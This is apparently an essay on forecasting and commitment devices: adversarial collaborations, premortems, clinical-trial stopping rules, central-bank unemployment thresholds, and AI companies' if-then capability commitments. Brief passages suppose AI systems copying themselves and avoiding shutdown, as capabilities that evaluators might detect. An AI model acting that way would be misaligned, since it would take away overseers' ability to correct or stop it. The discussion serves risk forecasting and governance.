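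Some scientists now let their opponents help control the terms of a test. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart et al., 2026) describes experiments to test three theories of consciousness. One theory predicts that people will perceive space differently around the eye's blind spot, where part of the visual cortex lacks its usual input. The other two predict little or no distortion, though one also allows for a "modest" effect, which leaves some flexibility. The researchers published simulated results for each theory, and the leading proponents of all three must agree to any later change in the protocol.

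Participants in adversarial collaborations sometimes change their minds. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." These figures probably overstate how often participants change their minds, since no one who had abandoned a collaboration responded.

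Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2023, in a project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics, mostly superforecasters, who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and 11 experts who were concerned that it might. Over eight weeks, the participants looked for "cruxes," questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments.

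One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics said a real demonstration would affect them more than theoretical arguments had. The concerned group said they would worry less if years of progress passed without such a demonstration.

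Yet the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. This is an average over the possible answers, so an unlikely answer could still change someone's forecast a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues note that if one question could settle most of the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Much of their disagreement concerned what would happen after 2030, such as how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field. Neither side would have to concede much on that because of a forecast about 2030, even if they had carefully written down how they would update.

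Many of the questions will also resolve at around the same time. The researchers did not establish how strongly the answers depend on one another, so we can't simply add up the participants' separate updates. For example, if METR found that an AI system could copy itself, some of the other alarming answers would become more likely, and someone who counted each as independent evidence would change her mind too much.

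## Premortems

Kahneman and Treisman could explain away a failed prediction within minutes of seeing the result, though neither had thought of the explanation when they agreed to the test. A premortem tries to use this ability earlier. People imagine that a plan has already failed, hoping to think of the reasons while they can still change it.

### Klein's procedure

Klein runs the exercise after a team knows the plan but before it starts work. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep quiet for fear of giving offense. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until the team has recorded them all. The manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

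Other versions differ in their details. In *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout that draws on Klein's 2003 book, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows a complete disaster but not its cause, and the exercise takes about an hour. McDermott (2023), who learned the method from Klein, thinks half an hour is enough. People get two minutes to write reasons more specific than "budget," and two more at the end to write what each of them could do to make failure less likely. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company that went around the room three times, with the project leader speaking first to show that honesty was safe. The team's biggest worries were organizational, such as getting senior managers to sign off quickly.

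A premortem works partly by giving people permission to speak. At a class in 2022, Klein asked for comments on the agenda and got none. He then asked who had silently questioned it, and many people, including McDermott, raised their hands. Klein also describes a software project for military planners. One team member said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, but in the premortem he pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention. A forecaster who works alone has no colleagues to draw out, so any benefit must come from imagining the failure.

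### Why a premortem is not a forecast

An ordinary risk analysis lists what might go wrong and usually estimates how likely and how serious each problem would be. In a premortem, the leader tells the team to assume the plan has failed, so nobody has to argue about whether failure is likely. This makes it easier for doubters to speak up, but the finished list doesn't show how likely the plan is to fail. A team could probably think of fifteen causes of failure whether the plan was almost sure to succeed or almost sure to fail.

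*Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (Miller and Rosenblum, 2017), a guide from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes judging likelihood a separate step. Participants first explain the failure, then judge which explanations are at all likely, and then suggest changes to the plan. A forecaster would also have to decide afterwards whether to change her probability.

### Where the 30% comes from

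Klein wrote that when people imagine an event has already happened, their "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" rises by 30%. He credited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment measured the number of reasons people gave. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result can't show that anyone identified reasons "correctly."

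They also found that people gave longer explanations, with more specific episodes, when they took the event as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered less. The crystal ball probably helps because it leaves no doubt about the failure, and imagining oneself in the future may add little.

Other publications have repeated Klein's wording anyway. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), for example, says the exercise can improve engineers' ability to identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

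A 30% longer list is more likely to include the real cause of a failure, but the additional reasons could all be wrong. Asking for more reasons can even backfire. Sanna and Schwarz, in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either three or twelve thoughts about success or failure, some before a real exam and others just after learning their grades. The effect on the students' judgments depended on how easily the thoughts came as well as on their content. This fits Roese and Vohs's observation that people who struggle to think of alternatives start to doubt that the alternatives were plausible. Someone who strains to find a twelfth way to fail may therefore feel reassured. A group can avoid this because six people can each supply two or three reasons without much strain, but a lone forecaster should probably stop at a few good ones.

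### Lower confidence and longer lists

There is little direct evidence on premortems, and for a long time it was hard to find. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, looked for empirical evidence that the method works and found none. They missed at least one experiment, which Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*.

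In that experiment, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. The researchers compared five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins's summary, the premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Both changes might have been justified, but a drop in confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with, and the study did not establish how well the plan would have worked.

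In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott got a similar result with a more ordinary plan. They asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university giving them five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The reported effect was large, about 0.8 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, it made no significant difference whether people did the premortem alone or in a group. This is mildly encouraging for lone forecasters, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

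The best evidence that premortems help people foresee real problems comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff. They randomly assigned 101 experienced program managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that goes off near the target. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. The case was based on a real project, and expert judges scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at anticipating serious problems that the people running the real project had missed.

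That is impressive, but 101 people make at most 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same case. A team that lists more risks also has more chances of matching a real one, like the commentator with 20 indicators. This matters a lot if a forecaster later points to the one item on her list that came true, but hardly at all to a planner, who may lose little by guarding against something that never happens.

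Whether a premortem produces a longer list of reasons depends on what it is compared with. In one experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people gave about as many reasons when they imagined the worst case as when they did a premortem. In another experiment, with 82 people, the premortem produced more reasons. Practitioners are still enthusiastic. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear and energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and recommended the method as a best practice for finding risks.

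### Whether anyone acts on the list

The most encouraging evidence on results comes from a field study at Michigan Tech. Small teams drawn from 52 Army cadets faced six timed challenges, using either a short premortem or their usual way of checking a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer overall. *Premortem light* (2016), an earlier report of the study, gives the number of cadets as 48 and reports that the premortem also led to better plans. The study is small, though, and each challenge was over quickly, whereas an AI forecaster may have to watch for the items on her list for years.

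The evidence from longer projects is less encouraging. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members, that each spent a year making a video game. In their premortems, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels, for example. Yet few teams scaled back their designs, much as NASA kept flying the space shuttle after problems with its O-rings had been recorded.

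*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) reports the largest set of experiments, four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. After making a prediction or setting a goal, the premortem group imagined that they had done badly and gave at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome, or skipped the exercise. Everyone then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But the groups did not differ in how much they did to improve their results, even though the researchers paid for good results in every study except the one on health goals.

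People who did the premortem also tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Bad luck is a good explanation for a lost basketball bet. But people who imagined success gave fewer outside causes, which suggests bias, because luck should matter about as much to a correct prediction as to a wrong one. The comparison can't show whether the first group blamed luck too much or the second took too much credit.

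An AI forecaster could easily make the same mistake by filling her list with new laws, recessions and wars and leaving out the possibility that her theory is wrong. If she then filed the list, she would have recorded in advance the excuses that Tetlock's experts had to come up with afterwards. None of these experiments followed people through a real failure to see whether a premortem had made them less inclined to explain it away. Klein's claim that the exercise makes people quicker to notice early signs of trouble is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. The experiments give fairly good reason to expect a premortem to lower confidence, and some reason to expect it to help people identify causes they would otherwise have missed.

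### A premortem for an AI forecast

The exercise needs little adjustment for forecasts. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a version in which experts make a judgment, imagine that it has proved incorrect, and explain why. Because a numerical forecast can be wrong in either direction, the forecaster should do this twice, once imagining that the forecast was too high and once that it was too low. Doing it only once could make the forecast worse, because people find an outcome more likely after explaining it. Someone who thinks only about why AI might disappoint could lower an estimate that was already too low.

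Research on related exercises also favors looking in both directions. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) describes a study in which corporate finance chiefs gave 80% confidence ranges for future stock market returns. Only 33% of the ranges contained the true figure. Estimating a low, a middle and a high value separately raises the share of ranges that contain the truth by about 20 percentage points. Soll and colleagues think this works because it makes people consider evidence for a wider set of answers.

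Suppose the forecaster interested in insurers predicts, in December 2026, that the ten largest US insurers will settle 40% of their claims without human review in 2028. She gives an 80% chance that the figure will fall between 20% and 60%, a 10% chance that it will be lower, and a 10% chance that it will be higher. She then imagines that it is 2029 and the figure was 5%, and spends a few minutes writing down why. She does the same for 85%. To avoid blaming everything on the outside world, she includes at least one mistake of her own each time. Finally, she turns each cause into something she could observe by a certain date.

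| Imagined result | Cause | Sign | Date to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | New laws require a person to approve every claim | Two of the five most populous states have passed such a law | June 30, 2027 |
| 5% | AI systems pay too many fraudulent claims | One of the ten insurers withdraws a system and cites fraud | December 31, 2027 |
| 5% | She mistook company announcements for real use | Fewer than three of the ten report settling even 10% of claims automatically | March 31, 2028 |
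| 85% | Competition on price forces slower insurers to follow | One of the ten cuts its premiums and credits automatic settlement | December 31, 2027 |
| 85% | She underestimated how well AI systems would handle difficult claims | One of the ten lets an AI system settle injury claims by itself | June 30, 2027 |

A sign is useful only if it is more likely when the forecast is going to miss in that particular way than when it isn't. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that two of the large states will pass such a law by June 2027 if the final figure is going to be below 20%, and a 10% chance otherwise. If she initially put the chance of a figure that low at 10%, then by Bayes' rule she should raise it to about 36% if the laws pass and lower it to about 6% if they don't. An insurer's announcement of a small trial might be equally likely whatever the final figure, so it would leave her estimate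 at 10% and doesn't belong in the table. She has to supply these probabilities herself because the premortem produced only the causes.

Filing the table with her forecast also limits what she can say after a miss. Suppose the figure for 2028 is 8%. If no state has passed such a law, she can't blame legislators. If the insurers' reports in March 2028 showed that hardly any were settling claims automatically and she didn't change her forecast, anyone can see that she ignored her own warning. If the laws did pass, she can fairly say she named them in advance, provided she kept her list short.

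## Rules that tie an action to a future observation in policy and medicine

The forecaster with a table of warning signs could also promise what she will do if she sees one: "If two of the five most populous states have passed such a law by June 30, 2027, I will publish a revised forecast within a week." Medical researchers and central banks make public promises of this form, with patients' health or a country's economy at stake.

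### Forecasts and commitments

Breaking a precommitment is different from making a wrong forecast. If a central bank predicts that unemployment will fall below 7% next year and it doesn't, the bank made a mistake but broke no promise. If the bank promises not to raise interest rates until unemployment falls to 7%, and then raises them at 8%, it has broken its promise even if all its forecasts were right. Similarly, an AI company makes a forecast when it predicts that its next system will be dangerously capable, and a precommitment when it promises to withhold any system that is.

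The same words can express a forecast or a commitment. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said that it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low until at least late 2014. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, point out that this could have been a forecast that the economy would stay weak or a promise to keep rates low even if it recovered. They call statements that only forecast "Delphic," after the oracle at Delphi, and statements that commit the bank "Odyssean," after Odysseus (Ulysses), who had his sailors tie him to the mast. An Odyssean statement promises a departure from the bank's usual policy, so the bank will later be tempted to break it. By this test, someone who promises only what she would have done anyway is forecasting her own behavior, not committing to it.

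### Why people restrict their own choices

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, but knew he would lose control of himself when he did. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster lists several reasons for binding oneself. People may want protection against passion, a change in their preferences, or time inconsistency, where a plan that seems best now will no longer seem best when they have to carry it out. To bind themselves, they can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

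Elster once thought of constitutions as a form of self-binding, but a friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth. He notes that Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in his rowers' ears. When an organization announces a rule, it is therefore worth asking whether the people who wrote it will have to follow it themselves.

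Ulysses bound himself because he expected to become irrational, but *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a calm, well-informed and farsighted government can benefit from binding itself. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, it would be best to protect them with dams. If the government announces that it will never build the dams, people who understand its incentives won't believe it. They build the houses, and then the government builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it would be most efficient to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

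Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5% and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. If people expect no inflation, the government will want to create 2% inflation to lower unemployment to 4%. But people anticipate this, so they expect more inflation, until the government no longer thinks more jobs are worth still higher inflation. Suppose that happens at 4% inflation. Since everyone expected it, unemployment is back at 5%. If the government then created no inflation while people still expected 4%, unemployment would rise to 7%, so it keeps inflation at 4%. A government unable to create inflation would have the same 5% unemployment with stable prices.

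### When to stop a clinical trial

Researchers running a long trial have good reason to look at the results before the end. If the treatment works, patients in the comparison group are missing out, and if it is harmful, treated patients are in danger. But every look is another chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers look at five evenly spaced points, test at the usual 5% level each time, and stop as soon as the result is significant. A useless treatment will then appear to work about 14% of the time. This is lower than the roughly 23% (1 − 0.95^5) for five separate experiments because each look includes all the earlier data. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports simulations in which even two unadjusted looks raised the false positive rate above 8%.

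A stopping boundary solves this problem by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single analysis would need. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two standard versions. Pocock's rule uses the same cutoff at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule starts with a very strict cutoff and loosens it as data accumulate. Its cutoffs apply to the z-score, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. (A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.) With three evenly spaced looks, the cutoff at look *k* is 2.004 × √(3/*k*), which gives 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00. The table converts these cutoffs to p-values.

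| Look | Share of data collected | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | Two thirds | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 3 | All | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Overall false-positive rate | | about 11% | 5% | 5% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, researchers who get a p-value of 0.01 at the first look at the data must continue the study. The final test is still almost as easy to pass as it would have been without early looks. In the A/B testing simulations, one early look raised the largest sample a study might need from 500 to between 502 and 519, depending on which reasons for stopping were allowed.

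Researchers must set the boundaries before the trial starts. According to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, they can change the number and timing of their looks at the data during the trial if they have already fixed a "spending function," a formula for how much of the permitted 5% false-positive risk they may use by each point in the trial. This lets them adapt the schedule without giving themselves extra chances of success.

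An independent data monitoring committee, rather than the people hoping for a good result, usually applies the boundary to the early results and recommends whether to stop the trial. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, researchers should describe how independent the committee is from those who run, sponsor or fund the trial, who will see the early results, and who will make the final decision to stop.

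The committee still has to use judgment. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial of whether treating symptomless yeast infections in pregnancy prevents premature birth. The boundary is a p-value of 0.0031 halfway through and 0.0497 at the end. The committee must also consider side effects, the quality of the data and new evidence from other trials. It can only advise the trial's steering group, which decides whether to stop.

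A malaria trial in Kenya that compared a mosquito repellent with a placebo left even more to its researchers' judgment. *Evaluation of the protective efficacy of a spatial repellent* explains that they could stop halfway if the repellent looked unlikely to succeed, but didn't have to. Continuing would not raise the false-positive rate, because they had set the cutoff for success without assuming they would stop early for this reason. They could also continue if the repellent had already passed the test for success, since the advisory group that would evaluate it discouraged stopping early for benefit.

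Researchers therefore can't declare success before reaching these boundaries, which is what they are most likely to want to do, but they can use their judgment afterward. The protocols show what researchers promised, but not how often they and their committees kept those promises.

### Two unemployment thresholds

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed and the Bank of England cut interest rates almost to zero. They worried that at the first signs of recovery, investors would expect rates to rise soon, which would push up borrowing costs and end the recovery. Both banks tried to prevent this by tying their policy to unemployment. Charles Evans, president of the Chicago Fed and a coauthor of Campbell's paper, had proposed in 2011 that the Fed begin raising rates only when unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%.

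In December 2012 the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep its main rate between 0 and 0.25% at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable. The Fed said only that it "currently anticipates" this policy, and that it would consider other information too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*, Fed chairman Ben Bernanke said the threshold implied a first rate increase in 2015, the same year as in the Fed's earlier guidance.

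The Bank of England followed in August 2013, when unemployment was 7.8%. It intended to keep its rate at 0.5% at least until unemployment fell to 7% (Bank of England, *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance*, 2013). Three "knockouts" could cancel this guidance: a forecast of inflation at 2.5% or more in 18 to 24 months, unstable expectations of inflation, or a threat to the financial system that regulators couldn't contain by other means.

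The Bank distinguished a threshold from a trigger. A trigger would have required it to raise rates as soon as unemployment reached 7%, while a threshold only required it to reconsider. It rejected a trigger because no single number could summarize the state of the economy, though it acknowledged that a threshold might influence people less. It also decided against naming a date. People could not tell from a date how the Bank would respond to surprises, and if the Bank changed the date, they might think it had simply broken its word.

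Unemployment then fell much faster than expected. In August 2013 the Bank of England had forecast that it would stay above 7% until summer 2016, according to City AM's *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast*. The Bank's minutes show that even in January 2014, outside forecasters did not expect it to reach 7% until February 2015. It fell below 7% in February 2014, and in May the Bank reported that the guidance had "ceased to apply."

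By then the Bank of England had already replaced its threshold. Its *Inflation Report* (2014), published in February, said that the Bank would try to use up the economy's spare capacity over two to three years and would raise rates only gradually. The Federal Reserve dropped its own threshold in March, when unemployment was 6.7%, and said it would instead assess progress toward full employment and 2% inflation using "a wide range of information."

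### Whether the banks broke a promise

The banks' defense is that they learned something. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014), Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, said that the job market had improved faster than the Fed anticipated while inflation had been lower. The Fed could easily say that rates should stay low when unemployment was far above 6.5%. As unemployment neared that level, people wanted to know what would happen next, and she thought one number was no longer enough to answer them. The Fed had already said in December 2013 that it would probably keep rates low "well past" the threshold.

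A less charitable view is that the central banks dropped their numerical thresholds just as the thresholds were about to matter. CNN Money (2014) reported that the Fed changed its guidance because the 6.5% unemployment threshold wasn't leaving it much "wiggle room." The new guidance, which referred to a wide range of information, was also much harder to hold against the Fed because almost any decision would be compatible with it.

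Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Minneapolis Fed, voted against the new wording. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Statement on Dissenting Vote at March 19, 2014, Meeting* (2014), he argued that it created uncertainty and made the Fed seem willing to accept inflation below 2%. He would have promised to keep rates low at least until unemployment fell below 5.5%, as long as projected inflation stayed below 2.25%. But he and all the other voting members agreed to replace the old number, according to Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*.

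The Fed and the Bank of England kept their promise not to raise rates too early, although they were accused of breaking a promise. The Fed first raised rates in December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%, and the Bank of England waited until November 2017. The Bank also reconsidered its policy as unemployment neared 7%, as it had said it would, and published its reasons.

However, the promise was easy to keep because inflation was lower than expected, so both banks wanted low rates anyway. A commitment is tested only when whoever made it would prefer to break it, and nobody knows what the banks would have done if unemployment had stayed high while inflation rose to just below their limits.

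The thresholds were poor guides to when rates would rise. US unemployment fell below 6.5% in April 2014, about twenty months before the first increase. Bernanke's forecast that rates would rise in 2015 was right, even though the threshold was meant to be more informative than a date. Such guidance may still have been useful. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) used a model to estimate what would have happened if the Fed had stuck to its pre-crisis behavior as far as possible. It found that the Fed's guidance made things worse in the first years after the crisis, but that its Odyssean guidance seems to have helped the economy from late 2011.

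### The argument for rules

Until 1977, as the economist Stanley Fischer (1988) noted, discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because policymakers with discretion could always choose to do what the rule required. Kydland and Prescott's argument against this has four premises:

1. What people do today depends partly on what they expect policymakers to do later.
2. People can predict policymakers' choices, at least roughly.
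3. Once people have acted, the best choice for policymakers may differ from the one they wanted people to expect.
4. Policymakers who are free to choose will make the choice that is best at that point.

So people will not believe some announcements that would have been useful if believed, and everyone can end up worse off than if policymakers had committed themselves in advance. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because a central bank faces similar choices repeatedly and may keep an inconvenient promise now in order to be believed next time. The argument also applies only when the first premise holds. If a government's plans for dams don't affect where people build, it loses nothing by waiting to see where the houses are.

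The strongest objection is that a rule binds people to an understanding that may be out of date. Kydland and Prescott showed that rules can help even when policymakers understand the economy perfectly, but real policymakers don't. In August 2013 the Bank of England's staff estimated that the economy could sustain an unemployment rate of about 6.5% in the medium term. Six months later they had lowered the estimate to between 6% and 6.5%, and the Bank thought the economy had spare capacity worth 1% to 1.5% of annual output. If 7% unemployment had been a trigger for raising rates, the Bank would have had to raise them despite that spare capacity, and with inflation already at its 2% target.

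Exceptions such as the knockouts help, but people can write them only for problems they foresee, and adding "or if circumstances change" restores discretion. The economist Milton Friedman, however, saw ignorance as a reason to prefer a fixed rule. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, he thought that policymakers with poor information and imperfect tools could destabilize the economy by trying to help, so it would be safer to let the money supply grow at a fixed rate. The choice between a rule and discretion therefore depends on whether an outdated rule would do more damage than a bad decision.

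Delay, one of Elster's devices, suggests a compromise. Policymakers could change a rule, but only for future cases and after a waiting period. They could then correct mistakes, but couldn't escape the rule at the moment it applied to them. However, they would have to follow a bad rule for a while.

The Fed has recently moved further toward discretion. *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh* (Daly, 2026) reports that the Fed dropped forward guidance altogether in its first policy statement under Warsh. *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he has also begun a review of how the Fed makes and communicates decisions.

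### What helped the rules hold

The trial boundaries had three advantages that the unemployment thresholds mostly lacked: a stable measure, an independent judge, and a known consequence of breaking the rule.

The Bank of England looked for a stable measure. It considered economic growth, but the official figures change too much after publication. Between 1993 and 2013, the first estimates showed annual growth rising above 3% on four occasions, and revisions erased two within six months. The latest figures showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. Unemployment figures come out monthly and change little afterwards, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But the same unemployment rate came to imply something different about the economy, because employers hired many more people than the Bank had expected given how much the economy grew. A trial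 avoids much of this problem by comparing two groups of patients over the same period, so a change in ordinary care, for example, affects both.

The banks also judged their own rules. The Bank of England recognized that its inflation forecast relied on its own estimate of spare capacity and might fail to predict rising prices if that estimate was wrong. It therefore added outside measures of expected inflation and left the judgment about financial stability to a separate committee, which had to make any warning public. But the committee that had set the 7% threshold still decided what to do once unemployment reached it.

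When researchers ignore a stopping boundary, anyone who knows how often they looked at the data can calculate how far the false-positive rate has risen and discount the result accordingly. A central bank that abandons a threshold risks its credibility, which is much harder to measure. Kocherlakota thought the Fed's new wording had weakened its credibility on inflation, while Yellen insisted that the Fed was still fully committed to its 2% goal, and they had no agreed way to find out who was right.

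## Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have made promises much like the central banks', but triggered by a dangerous capability instead of an unemployment rate. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described these "if-then commitments" in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, a developer whose AI model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay releasing the model, or even stop developing it, until they are ready.

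### How an if-then commitment works

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The "tripwire" is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in a form that reliably withholds such advice, even from determined users. The developer must also make it very hard for terrorists to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. A developer who can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

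People who disagree about when AI will reach a capability threshold can accept the same commitment to add safeguards at that point. Someone who thinks the threshold is decades away expects the commitment to require little more than some testing, while someone who thinks it is imminent expects to need safeguards soon.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would give one group of novices the model and another group only textbooks and a search engine, then see who could build a weapon. They can substitute harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but such trials are slow and expensive. In 2024 developers mostly relied on tests much easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these would make a poor adviser, so the tests can show that a model is safe. They cannot show that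 it is dangerous, because a model that does well may still be no help in a laboratory. Once models pass these tests, developers know much less about how close the models are to the tripwire. Karnofsky proposed leaving a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

By mid-2024 three leading companies had published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen had said they would have one by early 2025. OpenAI rated its models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, one of which it has since removed. It would release only models that rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any that still rated "critical." Google DeepMind described dangerous levels of capability and a range of safeguards, but decided case by case which safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause or "implement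 additional protocols," which left it considerable discretion. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

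Anthropic changed the details of its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. In October 2024 it demoted one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing instead of stronger safeguards. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because predefined tests might miss new dangers or lead to too much caution. In May 2025 it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards. That same month, according to the change log on its website, it amended the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

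Narrowing a standard in the month it takes effect looks uncomfortably like changing a trial's primary outcome shortly before the results come in. Each of Anthropic's changes may still have been sensible. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025, thinks stopping sophisticated insiders was never realistic in the time available. Anthropic also publishes the old versions, so outsiders can see what it changed, as they can with a trial registry.

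### Version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In it, the company acknowledges that the previous policy had committed it to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which include the more demanding safeguards, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

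Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic's own are weaker. Both situations depend on facts about competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies.

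Anthropic must publish two kinds of document in place of the old promise. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that are "not hard commitments" but that Anthropic will grade publicly.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its rules. By January 1, 2027, the system was to do at least as well as all the participants combined in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The company said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and it reported reaching the goal on October 6, 2026. This is a better dated record than most because it has a deadline, a test the system could have failed,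 and a rough statement of confidence, though Anthropic graded the result itself.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defended it in his own name on the day it came out. He admitted that it had been easy to think Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast," and that the company was responsible for that impression. He thought such binding was a mistake, for reasons beyond competition.

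As people at Anthropic understood them, the higher safety levels would have required the company to protect its model weights from state-backed theft. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to require those levels. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic could not be ready by then unless it paused, potentially for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

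He also no longer believed that a pause would alarm anyone. In 2023 he had imagined a single threshold that a model would reach early enough for a pause to prevent harm but late enough for it to persuade governments. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that stopped in this "grey zone" would look deluded and its competitors would carry on.

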